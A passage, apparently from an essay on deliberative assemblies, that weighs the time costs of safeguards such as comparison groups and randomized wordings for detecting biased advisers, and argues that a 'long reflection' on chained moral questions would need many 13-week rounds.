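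A government in a hurry would be tempted to cut the wait, which takes up most of the schedule. If it kept the comparison group and the random wordings, which add hardly any time, it could still learn on the second Sunday whether the advisers favored one side, but not how much of the change would last. That may be an acceptable risk for a law that expires in three years, if the groups agree.

The long reflection would need far more than one round, because moral questions often build on one another. How much a hen's suffering matters depends partly on what suffering is and which creatures can feel it, so citizens would have to settle those questions first. Ten such questions in sequence, at 13 weeks each, would take two and a half years, and a six-month version has room for only two rounds. The review clause, which protects the assembly against mistakes the other safeguards missed, would not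 help with a decision to send ships to other stars.
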